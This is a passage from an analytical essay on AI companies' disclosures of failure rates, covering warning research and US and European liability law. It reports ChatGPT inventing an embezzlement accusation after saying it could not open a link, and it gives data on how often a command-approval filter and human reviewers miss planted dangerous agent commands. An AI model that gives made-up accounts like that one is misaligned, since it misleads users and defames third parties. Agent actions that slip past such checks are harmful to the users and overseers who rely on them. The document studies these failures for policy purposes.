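Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think lawmakers rely far too much on disclosure. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failure of Mandated Discourse*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) trace the failures to the politics of passing disclosure rules, the incentives of the companies that must follow them and the limits on what people can do with the information. They argue that the rules often harm the people they are meant to help. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urge policymakers to ask which problems need a response and what would reduce them.

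They criticize disclosure that the law requires, whereas AI companies have published many of their failure rates voluntarily. Readers face much the same problem either way. Someone who uses ten apps gets ten sets of terms and warnings, and most people don't think reading them all carefully is worth the time. In 2016 Lisa Robinson, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser added that warning labels often fail to distinguish large risks from small ones. The notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" has this defect, since a user sees the same words under a recipe and under an answer about drug doses.

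*Defending Disclosure*, a scholar's reply in The Regulatory Review, accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of overreaching and ignoring many situations where mandatory disclosure seems to work. In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb treats the best design for disclosure as an open question.

Young and colleagues describe two field experiments that help explain why some warnings work and others fail. In one, researchers posted a sign about protective eyewear and watched 420 racquetball players. Ten percent wore it, no more than when there was no new sign. The university already had signs nearby that strongly recommended eyeguards, so the players learned nothing new, and eyeguards are a nuisance to wear. In the other, researchers put scaffolding in front of three adjacent doors and watched 4,620 people approach. A sign that mentioned overhead construction and told people to use the center door significantly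 increased the share who avoided the dangerous doors. This sign gave people new information and told them exactly what to do, and following it took a few extra steps. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these features mattered most.

Plain black text worked as well as a colored panel with a symbol in both experiments. Wogalter and colleagues put more weight on color, bold type and borders, but much of their evidence concerns whether people notice a warning or how hazardous they rate the product. (Young and his coauthors worked for a safety consultancy and ran some of the studies they review.)

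The effort a warning demands seems to affect whether people comply. In another experiment, a sign on a broken door had almost no effect unless another door was close by. Andrews summarizes Argo and Main as finding that people comply more when doing so takes more effort, which conflicts with this result and may be an error in the summary.

Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning include a word that attracts attention, identify a specific hazard and its consequences, and explain how to avoid the hazard. They also recommend placing the warning close to the hazard in time and space. "Can make mistakes" doesn't identify a specific hazard or consequence, or indicate when to worry. Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing commands on high-stakes infrastructure is much better, because a developer knows when it applies and what to do.

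OpenAI's August 2025 admission was specific, but the company published it on its website rather than in the chats it described. Users might miss even a warning inside the chat, because people notice warnings most when they first use a product, and those who have very long conversations with a chatbot are often its most experienced users.

### Warnings that later increased sales

Some experiments suggest that a warning can eventually make a product more attractive. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, showed 71 smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar cigarette brand, with or without a health warning, and then offered them packs for delivery within a day or in three months. They also showed 74 women an advertisement for an artificial sweetener and let them order it either immediately or two weeks later. The table gives the average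 number of packs that people chose to buy:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivery within 24 hours | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarettes, delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, ordered immediately | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener, ordered two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |

The warning reduced sales when the purchase was immediate and increased them when there was a delay. Steinhart and colleagues explain this with construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in more general terms. In their account, a warning in an advertisement describes a danger but also makes the advertiser seem honest for mentioning a drawback. After a delay, people think less about the particular danger but still see the advertiser as honest.

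Two further studies tested this explanation. In one, 76 men saw an advertisement for a hair-loss medication that either mentioned weight gain as a side effect or didn't. The warning initially made no difference to how trustworthy they found the advertisement, but two weeks later the men who had seen the warning rated the advertisement's trustworthiness at 4.88 out of 7, compared with 3.35 for the others. In the other study, all 34 men saw an advertisement for an erectile-dysfunction drug that included a warning. They trusted the advertisement more, and worried less about side effects, when they thought the drug would launch the following year rather than soon.

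The samples were small, and several comparisons only just reached statistical significance or narrowly missed it. Among smokers who saw the warning and expected delivery in three months, the standard deviation was 7.38 packs, larger than the average of 5.16, so a few big orders could account for much of the difference. Part of the reversal arose because people who saw no warning bought far less when there was a delay. All the warnings appeared in advertisements that promised some benefit, which most safety documents do less directly.

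The meta-analyses don't settle whether the effect is real. Of the 37 cigarette experiments, 36 measured responses immediately after people saw the warning, so they would have missed a reversal weeks later. The four-week trial on smokers' own packs is better evidence against a general backfire, although it compared picture warnings with text warnings and reminded people of the danger every time they took out a cigarette.

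If the mechanism applies to AI, it would most affect disclosures that people read once and remember vaguely. A developer who read Anthropic's March post might remember months later that the company was frank about its filter, but forget that the filter missed 17 percent of dangerous actions. Steinhart and colleagues wanted to know whether it matters that a warning is voluntary, as Anthropic's was, but most participants in their pilot studies didn't believe that a company would warn them voluntarily.

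### Disclaimers on chatbots

Experiments with AI systems mostly concern factual errors rather than failures of safety filters, but they test the same kind of generic disclaimer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed these experiments in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, focusing on systems that people take to speak for an organization, such as a company's service chatbot. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most studies measure only whether people relied on an answer, but a user can doubt an answer and still act on it.

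General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. Kıyak and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, and the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not affect whether they took the chatbot's advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that a warning about AI as a source of information lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false AI-generated claims.

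Bo and colleagues (2025) tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people, who solved logic problems and estimated quantities with a chatbot's help. Each measure reduced overreliance on the chatbot in at least some versions of the task. But people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad, and in some conditions they became more confident after relying on the chatbot poorly.

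General distrust of a chatbot's answers helps users little. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a disclaimer makes a user reject one answer in five at random. On average, the user rejects two wrong answers and 18 right ones. To do better, the user has to know which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Some more specific measures did help. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe the evidence for targeted warnings as promising but limited. Field studies of organizations' own chatbots are rare.

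Companies also undermine their own disclaimers when they advertise a system as reliable. The people who know least about AI tend to be the most receptive to it, so the users who most need a warning may start out with the least doubt. A user can follow a link to check a fact, but someone who confides in a chatbot during a crisis has no comparable way to check whether a safeguard has just failed.

### Approving an agent's commands

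Claude Code's permission prompts avoid many of these problems because they show the user the exact command just before the agent runs it. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic studied how well people use these prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

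The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly. But some of the decline could arise because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and so account for more of the later ones.

Anthropic ran this study in support of a change it wanted to make, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Developers whose own files are at stake may well look harder, but people who know they are being evaluated are probably more careful than usual. Even if working developers rejected dangerous commands at two or three times the 13.6 percent rate, they would still approve most of them.

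Anthropic's usage data are harder to interpret. In its newer data, users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, a figure with the same limitation as the 93 percent it reported earlier. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex, but people can reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently.

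Many users evidently deal with constant warnings by turning them off. About 62 percent have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can delete files or change a system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

In this study, a human reviewer would have added little to the filter. Auto mode blocked 937 of the planted commands and missed 116. The testers stopped six of those 116, or about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, so people and the filter seem to have trouble with some of the same commands. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

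This is a problem for any company that discloses a filter's miss rate and relies on users to catch what gets through. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand is sensible, but it is hard to follow for someone who has approved 50 routine commands that day. Auto mode might make it easier, because it normally returns to manual approval only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users would see far fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would probably involve real danger. Anthropic has not reported whether people read those prompts more carefully.

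## When an adequate warning moves liability to the user

Under American product law, it mostly doesn't matter how many people follow a warning. In a failure-to-warn case, the court asks whether the warning was adequate. If it was, the claim usually fails, even if the company knew that many users would skip the warning, and the user bears the loss unless another claim succeeds. So the liability of an AI company that publishes a failure rate depends heavily on whether a court would find that disclosure adequate. Courts developed this test in cases about saws, pills and medical implants, and it is uncertain how far it applies to AI, partly because lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot is a product.

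### The test for adequacy

Product liability is mostly state law, but many state courts draw on the Restatements of Torts, which are general rules written by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, professors and lawyers. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second), from 1965, makes sellers strictly liable for defective products. Its comment j is one of the American rules most favorable to a company that discloses a risk. Under that comment, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective.

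Under section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third), from 1998, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Rheingold and Feinglass (1997) point out in *Risk-Utility Analysis in the Failure to Warn Context* that words like "foreseeable" and "reasonable" bring in the ordinary standard of negligence. A company is not liable for failing to mention a danger that nobody could have predicted.

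Twerski and Henderson explain in *Fixing Failure to Warn* (2015) that sellers also don't have to warn about obvious dangers, because an obvious danger serves as its own warning. The two law professors drafted the product rules in the Restatement (Third). Most adults probably know by now that chatbots get facts wrong, but few would guess that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. If so, the notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" covers the part of the risk that least needs a warning.

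A plaintiff must show both that the warning was inadequate and that a better one would have prevented the injury. The court therefore has to guess how someone would have responded to a warning that was never given. Many states help plaintiffs with a heeding presumption, under which the court assumes that the person would have followed an adequate warning unless the company produces evidence to the contrary. Texas adopted it first, in 1972, and states including New Jersey, Ohio and Oklahoma followed. Montana and Nevada refused to adopt it, and a federal court stated in 2007 that no California court had done so. That could matter a good deal for chatbot cases, because many of them are in California.

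The presumption is hard to reconcile with experiments such as one in which only 17 percent of people followed the label on a file cabinet. Twerski and Henderson once criticized the presumption but now accept a version of it, partly because the person who needed the warning may be dead or severely disabled by trial.

Companies sometimes defeat a claim at this stage. In a 2010 drug case, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire rejected the failure-to-warn claim because the patient's doctor had prescribed the drug without reading its label, so different wording could not have changed the decision to prescribe it. A plaintiff may still be able to argue that the company put the warning in the wrong place. Under Georgia law, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona summarized it in *In re Bard IVC Filters Products Liability Litigation* (2017), a company can fail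 to warn by giving an inadequate warning or by not communicating the warning adequately to the user. A company that reports a weakness only in a system card is open to the second charge, however precise its figures are.

Twerski and Henderson think courts are too easy on plaintiffs in warning cases. Most courts require a plaintiff in a design case to identify a specific alternative design, but a plaintiff in a warning case can often just call the warning inadequate. Twerski and Henderson would require a "reasonable alternative warning", meaning the plaintiff must specify what the company should have told people and how.

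One of their examples is *Moran v. Faberge*, a 1975 Maryland case. A teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the burst of fire burned her friend. The cologne had gone 27 years without an accident, and its vapor ignited only within a quarter of an inch of a flame. Maryland's highest court reinstated a verdict for the friend, although nobody had proposed a specific warning. Twerski and Henderson think a big red warning would have grossly overstated the danger, and small, accurate print would probably have gone unread.

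Rheingold, a trial lawyer who had handled many warning cases, and Feinglass disagree with this kind of cost-benefit analysis. They argue that adding a few words costs a manufacturer almost nothing, that courts can't measure the harm from "information overload", and that a well-organized label can carry a lot of information. One case they cite is *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968), in which a federal appeals court held that a vaccine maker had a duty to warn people of a one-in-a-million chance of catching polio from the vaccine.

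A plaintiff suing over a chatbot could probably meet Twerski and Henderson's requirement more easily than one suing over cologne. A chatbot can display a particular message at a particular point in a conversation, without the space limits of a label, and the company can test beforehand what users do when they see it. But users may still start ignoring the messages, and a plaintiff would still have to show that the message would have made this user stop.

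### General and specific warnings

Two well-known cases seem to disagree about how specific a warning must be. In *Hood v. Ryobi* (1999), Wilson Hood removed the blade guards from his new miter saw because they got in the way of a cut. As he kept using the saw without them, the blade flew off, taking part of his thumb and cutting his leg. Labels on the saw and passages in the manual told users to keep the guards on, and some of them mentioned serious injury. Hood argued that he thought the guards only kept fingers and clothing away from the blade, and that nobody had told him the blade could come off. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him. It held that a warning must be reasonable but need not be exhaustive, and worried that listing every possible accident would make labels too long to be useful.

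Carole MacDonald, the plaintiff in *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985), had a stroke after taking Ortho's contraceptive pills for about three years. Ortho had warned her that the pills could cause abnormal blood clotting, that this could be fatal, and that clots could form in the brain. But the warning did not use the word "stroke", and she testified that she would not have taken the pills if she had known about that risk. The jury found for her, and the trial judge overturned the verdict. The highest court in Massachusetts reinstated it because a jury could reasonably decide that a warning about blood clots failed to convey what a stroke does to a person.

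The courts applied the laws of different states, but the cases also involve different kinds of warning. Rheingold and Feinglass describe a distinction between warnings that tell people how to use a product safely and warnings that help them decide whether to use it at all. The instruction to leave the guards on would have protected Hood whatever he thought they were for. MacDonald couldn't take the pills in some safer way. Her only real decision was whether to take them, and for that she needed to know how bad the outcome might be. (Rheingold and Feinglass themselves doubt that this second kind of warning matters much in practice, since most of the litigation concerns safe use.)

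AI companies give both kinds of warning. Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes by hand resembles the warning in Hood's case, because a developer can follow it without knowing why the filter fails or how often. A miss rate of 17 percent mostly helps a developer decide whether to use auto mode, so courts might reasonably expect more detail about the size of the risk and what could go wrong.

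On its own, OpenAI's statement that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" has the same weakness as "blood clots". It is accurate but doesn't convey that the chatbot might give a suicidal person a dangerous answer. OpenAI's post went on to give an example about suicide, which makes the warning much better for anyone who saw it.

### The blood-clot filter that failed more often

The closest precedent for a company that admits its safeguard can fail, but not how often, also involves a filter. In 2005, the medical device company C. R. Bard introduced the G2, a small metal filter meant to catch blood clots before they reach the lungs. Doctors implant it in the inferior vena cava, the large vein that carries blood from the lower body to the heart.

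Sherr-Una Booker's doctor implanted a Bard vena cava filter in June 2007, when she was 37. By 2014 the filter had tilted, pierced the wall of the vein and broken, and a piece had reached her heart, according to MassDevice's *No new trial for Bard in 4m vena cava filter loss*. The surgery to remove the pieces damaged a heart valve, which surgeons had to repair in another operation. One piece is still embedded in the vein.

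Bard had warned doctors about all three failures. In its instructions, it called fracture "a known complication of vena cava filters", listed migration and perforation, and acknowledged that such complications had been associated with deaths. But Bard's own analyses had found that the G2 broke, moved and pierced the vein significantly more often than competing filters, and the company left this off the label, as Judge Miller recounted for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *In re Bard IVC Filters Product Liability Litigation* (2020). Some of the wording was also reassuring, such as the statement that most reported fractures had caused no clinical harm, which Booker's evidence contradicted.

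The rulings in Booker's case contain few rates. Bard received ten reports of migration within two months of the launch, and its internal analyses indicated that the real failure rate was probably higher than those reports suggested. In a clinical study, nearly half of G2 patients reported an adverse event of some kind. The G2's predecessor, the Recovery, tilted in nearly a third of patients. Bard vigorously disputed Booker's account of this evidence. In a later case about another Bard model, the Meridian, the Superior Court of Arizona (2019) described evidence of a fracture rate up to three times that of other filters, but that figure was not part of Booker's case.

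The plaintiffs in the wider litigation, which involved thousands of patients, relied on a statistician, Rebecca Betensky, to compare Bard's retrievable filters with the Simon Nitinol, an older permanent filter that Bard also made. Her method appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *In re Bard IVC Filters Products Liability Litigation* (2018). If Bard sold $n_1$ of a newer filter and received $x_1$ reports of a given failure, and $n_2$ and $x_2$ are the same counts for the older one, the reporting risk ratio is

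$$\frac{x_1/n_1}{x_2/n_2}$$

Suppose there were 30 reports per 10,000 newer filters and 10 per 10,000 older ones, a ratio of 3. Doctors don't report every failure, but if they report one in five for both filters, the true rates are 150 and 50 per 10,000 and the ratio is still 3. If they report one in five for the newer filter but one in ten for the older, the true rates are 150 and 100, and the newer filter is only 1.5 times as risky.

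Betensky found ratios significantly above 1 for every retrievable filter and thought it implausible that uneven reporting could explain them all. Bard objected that she had left out the older filter's first ten years on the market, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns against using its database of such reports to compare devices. The judge, David Campbell, let her testify anyway. The data were the only evidence of Bard's failure rates, and Bard had used them internally to make similar comparisons. An AI company could calculate a similar ratio for two of its models from user reports and conversation counts, but uneven reporting could distort that ratio too if users of one model were more likely to complain.

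Bard mainly argued that it had warned of the exact complications Booker suffered, and that her doctor already knew such filters could fail. It also argued that Georgia law, which governed the case, doesn't require a manufacturer to compare its product's risks with those of other products. Campbell left the question to the jury. He declined to hold that manufacturers must always make such comparisons, but thought there was presumably a point where a product's risks "so depart from the norm" that not disclosing them makes the warning inadequate.

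Bard also argued that federal law blocked the claim. The FDA had cleared the G2 as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, but had not set requirements for how Bard should describe this design's risks. The trial court and the appeals court both found that federal law therefore did not block a claim under state law.

Booker also had to show that a better warning would have changed what her doctor did. The doctor testified that he would have used a different filter if he had known of one with a better safety profile, but that it was "difficult to say with certainty" whether he would have rejected the G2, since that depended on the problems of the alternatives. Campbell considered this enough to go to a jury. Someone who learns that a safety filter misses 17 percent of dangerous actions likewise has to know how the other options perform before deciding whether to reject it.

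In March 2018 the jury found that Bard had negligently failed to warn. It cleared Bard of negligent design and of strict liability for both design and failure to warn, according to Law360's *Bard Owes Injured Woman 1.6M In IVC Bellwether Jury Finds* (2018). The two findings on the warning are hard to reconcile, but Bard had not objected to the verdict in time. The jurors put Booker's harm at $2 million and held Bard 80 percent responsible, so its share was $1.6 million. The other 20 percent reflected a radiologist's failure to flag a visibly detached piece on a 2009 X-ray, according to Lieff Cabraser, a plaintiffs' law firm.

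The jury added $2 million in punitive damages. Evidence before the trial included a crisis plan for the Recovery filter. In it, Bard called comparison with other filters "problematic in many ways" and chose to avoid or downplay such comparison.

The Ninth Circuit upheld both awards in August 2020. On the warning, it held only that Georgia had no blanket rule against basing a claim on a missing comparison, so the jury could decide whether the warning was adequate. Courts applying Ohio and Illinois law have refused to require comparisons between drugs. Miller saw "some logic" in that, because manufacturers usually lack inside information about their competitors' products and consumers may struggle to evaluate it. But Bard had the information for a comparison, and the reader of its label was a doctor.

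The company won the verdict in the next test trial, which involved a Bard filter with similar failures. In another case, BioWorld reported, the patient lost the failure-to-warn claim because no evidence showed that an adequate warning would have stopped the doctor from using the filter.

*Booker* weakens the position of an AI company that relies on a statement like "safeguards can fail" when its own tests show that they fail unusually often. The comparison with competitors is harder to apply, because developers test their systems so differently that even an honest company may not know whether its failure rate is unusual. But a company can compare its own products, as the plaintiffs did with Bard's. By the reasoning in *Booker*, a jury could decide that someone choosing between GPT-4o and GPT-5 needed to see, when choosing, that OpenAI had found the newer model safer in mental health emergencies.

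### Warning a professional instead of the user

Bard had to warn Booker's doctor, not Booker, because under the learned intermediary rule the maker of a prescription drug or medical device satisfies its duty by adequately warning the doctor. The doctor can understand technical information, knows the patient's condition and decides which treatment to offer. Miller noted that a comparison of risks might mean nothing to a layperson but a great deal to a physician.

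Courts make exceptions when the doctor's role is small. In *MacDonald*, the Massachusetts court required Ortho to warn women directly, because they took an active part in choosing the pill and might see a doctor about it only once a year. In *Davis v. Wyeth*, the plaintiff received a vaccine at a mass clinic, where no doctor weighed the risks for each person, so the manufacturer had to make sure the warning reached the people being vaccinated.

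For AI, the obvious candidate for a learned intermediary is a business that builds its own product on a developer's model. The company that builds a diet app on the bare Claude Fable 5.1, for example, can read in the system card how much the model's failure rate rises without Anthropic's safety instructions, run its own tests and add its own safeguards. It is therefore much better placed than its users to act on the information.

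But the learned intermediary rule seems a poor fit here, because nobody at the company examines each user and decides whether the app suits someone with a history of anorexia. This looks more like the mass clinic than a doctor's appointment. The company also makes money from every new subscriber and has no doctor's duty to put that person's health first.

A related rule may work better. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn end users by selling to a sophisticated buyer that knows of the danger, if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on. Courts consider how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to warn end users, and whether the supplier could feasibly warn them itself.

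A model developer doesn't control what the diet app shows on screen, so it has a decent argument for relying on the app's maker to warn users. The argument is stronger if the developer gave the maker the failure rate for the setup the app uses. If the maker knew only the 0.5 percent attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 with all of Anthropic's safeguards on, it could hardly give users an adequate warning about an app that lacks those safeguards.

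Some professionals who use AI resemble the doctor in the original rule. A senior engineer who decides whether each project's team may run an agent in auto mode can weigh the miss rate against what is at stake in that project. If courts extended the rule to such people, the results could be harsh. In the New Hampshire drug case, the patient lost her failure-to-warn claim against the manufacturer because her doctor had not read the label. A user could similarly lose a claim against the developer because someone at another company never opened the system card. The rule doesn't help a developer when an ordinary person uses its chatbot at home, since there is no intermediary to warn.

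### Disclaimers and defamation

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case decided in Georgia in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT accurately summarized passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint, it responded that it could not open links. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary anyway, which falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

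Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* sets out three separate grounds on which the court ruled for OpenAI. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT produced made-up information, and he had seen several disclaimers and a message from ChatGPT that it couldn't read the document. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that its conduct met the higher standard of fault for claims by public figures. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage and wasn't seeking compensation for any.

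The court counted the disclaimers in OpenAI's favor, both as a reason for Riehl to doubt the output and as evidence that OpenAI had taken care. It also rejected the argument that releasing a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because that would make developers liable for every error, however hard they tried to prevent it. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for a company that publishes a failure rate, because it means that admitting to some errors does not amount to admitting negligence, at least in a Georgia defamation case.

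The disclaimers were addressed to Riehl, not to Walters, who was the subject of the false statement and had no say in how Riehl used ChatGPT. They could still matter to Walters's claim because defamation harms people through what others believe about them. If a warning makes the reader doubt a false statement, it can protect the person the statement is about. A warning doesn't protect a client in this way when an agent deletes the client's records, because the records are gone whether or not the developer expected mistakes. *Walters* is therefore weak support for using disclaimers to defend against claims about lost data or physical injuries.

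Even for defamation, the facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI. Riehl was connected with the foundation and knew about the lawsuit before he asked. Another user who saw the same disclaimers might have believed the summary and repeated it. Similarly, the medical students who saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were no less likely to take its advice. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the case as so weak that it offers limited insight into when AI companies might be liable. Goldman also observes that if such disclaimers are enough by themselves, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. A year later, on the media-law blog Inforrm, Nataly Tedone suggested that courts may give disclaimers less weight as AI becomes more accurate and people come to trust it.

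In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss a similar suit against Google. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's former chatbot, Bard, spread false claims that he had committed sexual assault. Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The article's account of the 36-page decision doesn't mention disclaimers, so the decision shouldn't be read as rejecting them. It also came at an earlier stage than the one in *Walters*. Adams had to decide whether Starbuck's allegations could support a claim, while the Georgia court had evidence about what Riehl knew and believed.

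### Accuracy under European law

European data protection law treats false statements about people differently. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate. noyb, a privacy organization based in Vienna, argues that a disclaimer cannot satisfy this duty. Its *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes the group's first complaint, made after ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it. noyb asked the Austrian regulator to investigate and impose a fine.

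The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill a third. The story was invented, but it correctly stated his home town and the number and genders of his children. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), Kleanthi Sardeli, one of its lawyers, argued that a company cannot escape a legal duty by announcing that it does not comply.

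Under the reasoning in *Walters*, Holmen would have a weak defamation claim if he was the only person who saw the story, since he knew it was false. noyb's argument doesn't have that problem because it is about the accuracy of the data, and a false accusation is inaccurate whether or not anyone believes it. Publishing a hallucination rate wouldn't help OpenAI against this argument, because even if ChatGPT were right about 99 people in 100, the data about the remaining person would still be wrong.

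noyb is a campaigning organization and was presenting its own side, but European regulators have taken a similar position on this point. The task force on ChatGPT set up by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reported in May 2024 that telling users about the system's unreliability was helpful but not enough to meet the accuracy requirement.

The duty has limits, because the GDPR requires companies only to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for. OpenAI could argue that it has taken the steps current technology allows. But that argument would depend on what it did to reduce the errors, and a disclaimer doesn't reduce them. By the time noyb filed the Norwegian complaint, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to search the internet when someone asked about a person, and it no longer called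 Holmen a murderer.

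## Why a warning does not replace a safer design

An adequate warning usually defeats a failure-to-warn claim, but most American courts still let an injured person argue that the company should have built a safer product. So even if every user of Claude Code's auto mode knew that its filter misses 17 percent of dangerous actions, a court could ask whether Anthropic should have chosen a filter that misses fewer.

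### Comment j and comment l

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), a plaintiff who claims a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was "not reasonably safe" without it. Silverglate, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts*, calls the requirement to prove an alternative design a controversial provision that favors manufacturers.

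Under comment l to that section, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so rather than give a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of the risk. The drafters reasoned that some users never receive a warning, some don't pay attention, and some aren't motivated enough to follow it. If no reasonable design would avoid the risk, an adequate warning is normally enough.

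How much risk a warning leaves therefore depends partly on how many people follow it, which has to be measured. In the file-cabinet experiment, 83 percent of participants did not follow the label, so a label like that would leave most of the risk. A warning that nearly everybody follows might leave very little.

The older rule in comment j, which accepts a product as long as it is safe when users heed its warning, favors sellers much more. *Remove Child Before Washing* (Moore and Lewis, 2021) asks whether a sticker telling people to keep their hands away from the blade would then protect the maker of a circular saw with no blade guard. Read literally, comment j suggests that it would. The drafters of the 1998 Restatement called this "unfortunate language". *The Puzzle of Comment j* (Owen, 2004) argues that the comment applies only to products such as alcohol, tobacco and prescription drugs,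 whose dangers nobody can design away. On that reading, comment j would help an AI company at most with the misses that no practicable filter could prevent.

Comment j still has force in South Carolina. The state's legislature adopted the comments to section 402A as the intent of its product liability statute, and the state's Court of Appeals has relied on comment j in several cases. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit, predicting how the state's highest court would rule, held that adequate warnings defeat a design claim there. But in July 2026, in *Near v. Enerco Group, Inc* (published by FindLaw), it asked the South Carolina Supreme Court to settle the question. The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5444* (2026), a bill that went to committee in March, would delete the clause adopting the comments, though it would mainly protect retailers and distributors.

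The *Near* case shows how harsh comment j can be. Doug Belger was in his nephew's workshop on a cold day when a propane heater apparently set his clothes on fire, and he died while recovering from the burns. According to the heater's manual, users should keep clothing at least 30 inches from its face, but Belger never received the manual or the hangtag with the other warnings. The only warning he could have seen was the word "HOT" stamped on the reflector. His estate argued that the heater needed a better guard. The trial court excluded the estate's expert on warnings, treated the warnings as adequate and dismissed the case without reaching the argument about the guard.

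Some other states protect sellers by statute when users ignore warnings. *Failure to Follow Warnings and Instructions*, an article in *In Compliance* by the product liability lawyer Kenneth Ross, lists Arizona, Indiana, New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2023, for example, the Indiana Court of Appeals ruled for the seller of a drum because the man who died had ignored its label, which told users not to cut the drum with a flame even when it was empty.

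A published failure rate might not help a company much even in these states. Comment j depends on users being able to follow the warning, and a miss rate contains no instruction to follow. A developer who knows that 17 percent of dangerous actions get through doesn't know which ones, and reviewing every command gives up most of the benefit of auto mode.

Another South Carolina rule fits disclosure better. It bars any recovery by a user who discovers a defect, knows of the danger and unreasonably keeps using the product. A developer who read the 17 percent figure and then let the agent work on the only copy of a client's records could lose under that rule.

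### The garbage truck and the tire

Leslie Uloth, a laborer for the town of Amesbury, Massachusetts, lost a foot in 1970 while collecting trash. He had started the compaction cycle at the back of the truck and lit a cigarette. When the engine got louder, he assumed the truck was about to move, jumped onto the rear step and lost his balance. The descending packer blade cut off his foot.

In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (1978), the jury found that a truck's makers had designed it negligently but had not negligently failed to warn. The makers appealed, arguing that a design claim should fail if the warnings are adequate or the danger is obvious. Justice Abrams rejected this argument for the highest court in Massachusetts, with no recorded dissent. She reasoned that a warning does little to prevent reflexes and momentary lapses, and that a worker who must either use a dangerous machine or quit cannot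 realistically act on one. The makers could have added side steps for the workers, a stop bar, or a lever that stops the blade when the worker lets go. Other companies already used several such devices. Abrams wrote that if a slight change in design would prevent a serious injury, the designer cannot avoid liability just by warning people of the danger.

Uloth had never received a warning about the blade. The Restatement's drafters based an illustration on his accident but added large red danger signs to both rear panels of the truck. In their version, the injured worker can still bring a design claim, because no sign can stop someone from losing his balance. A federal appeals court still cited the decision as authority in 2026, according to Go Syfert's *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* page.

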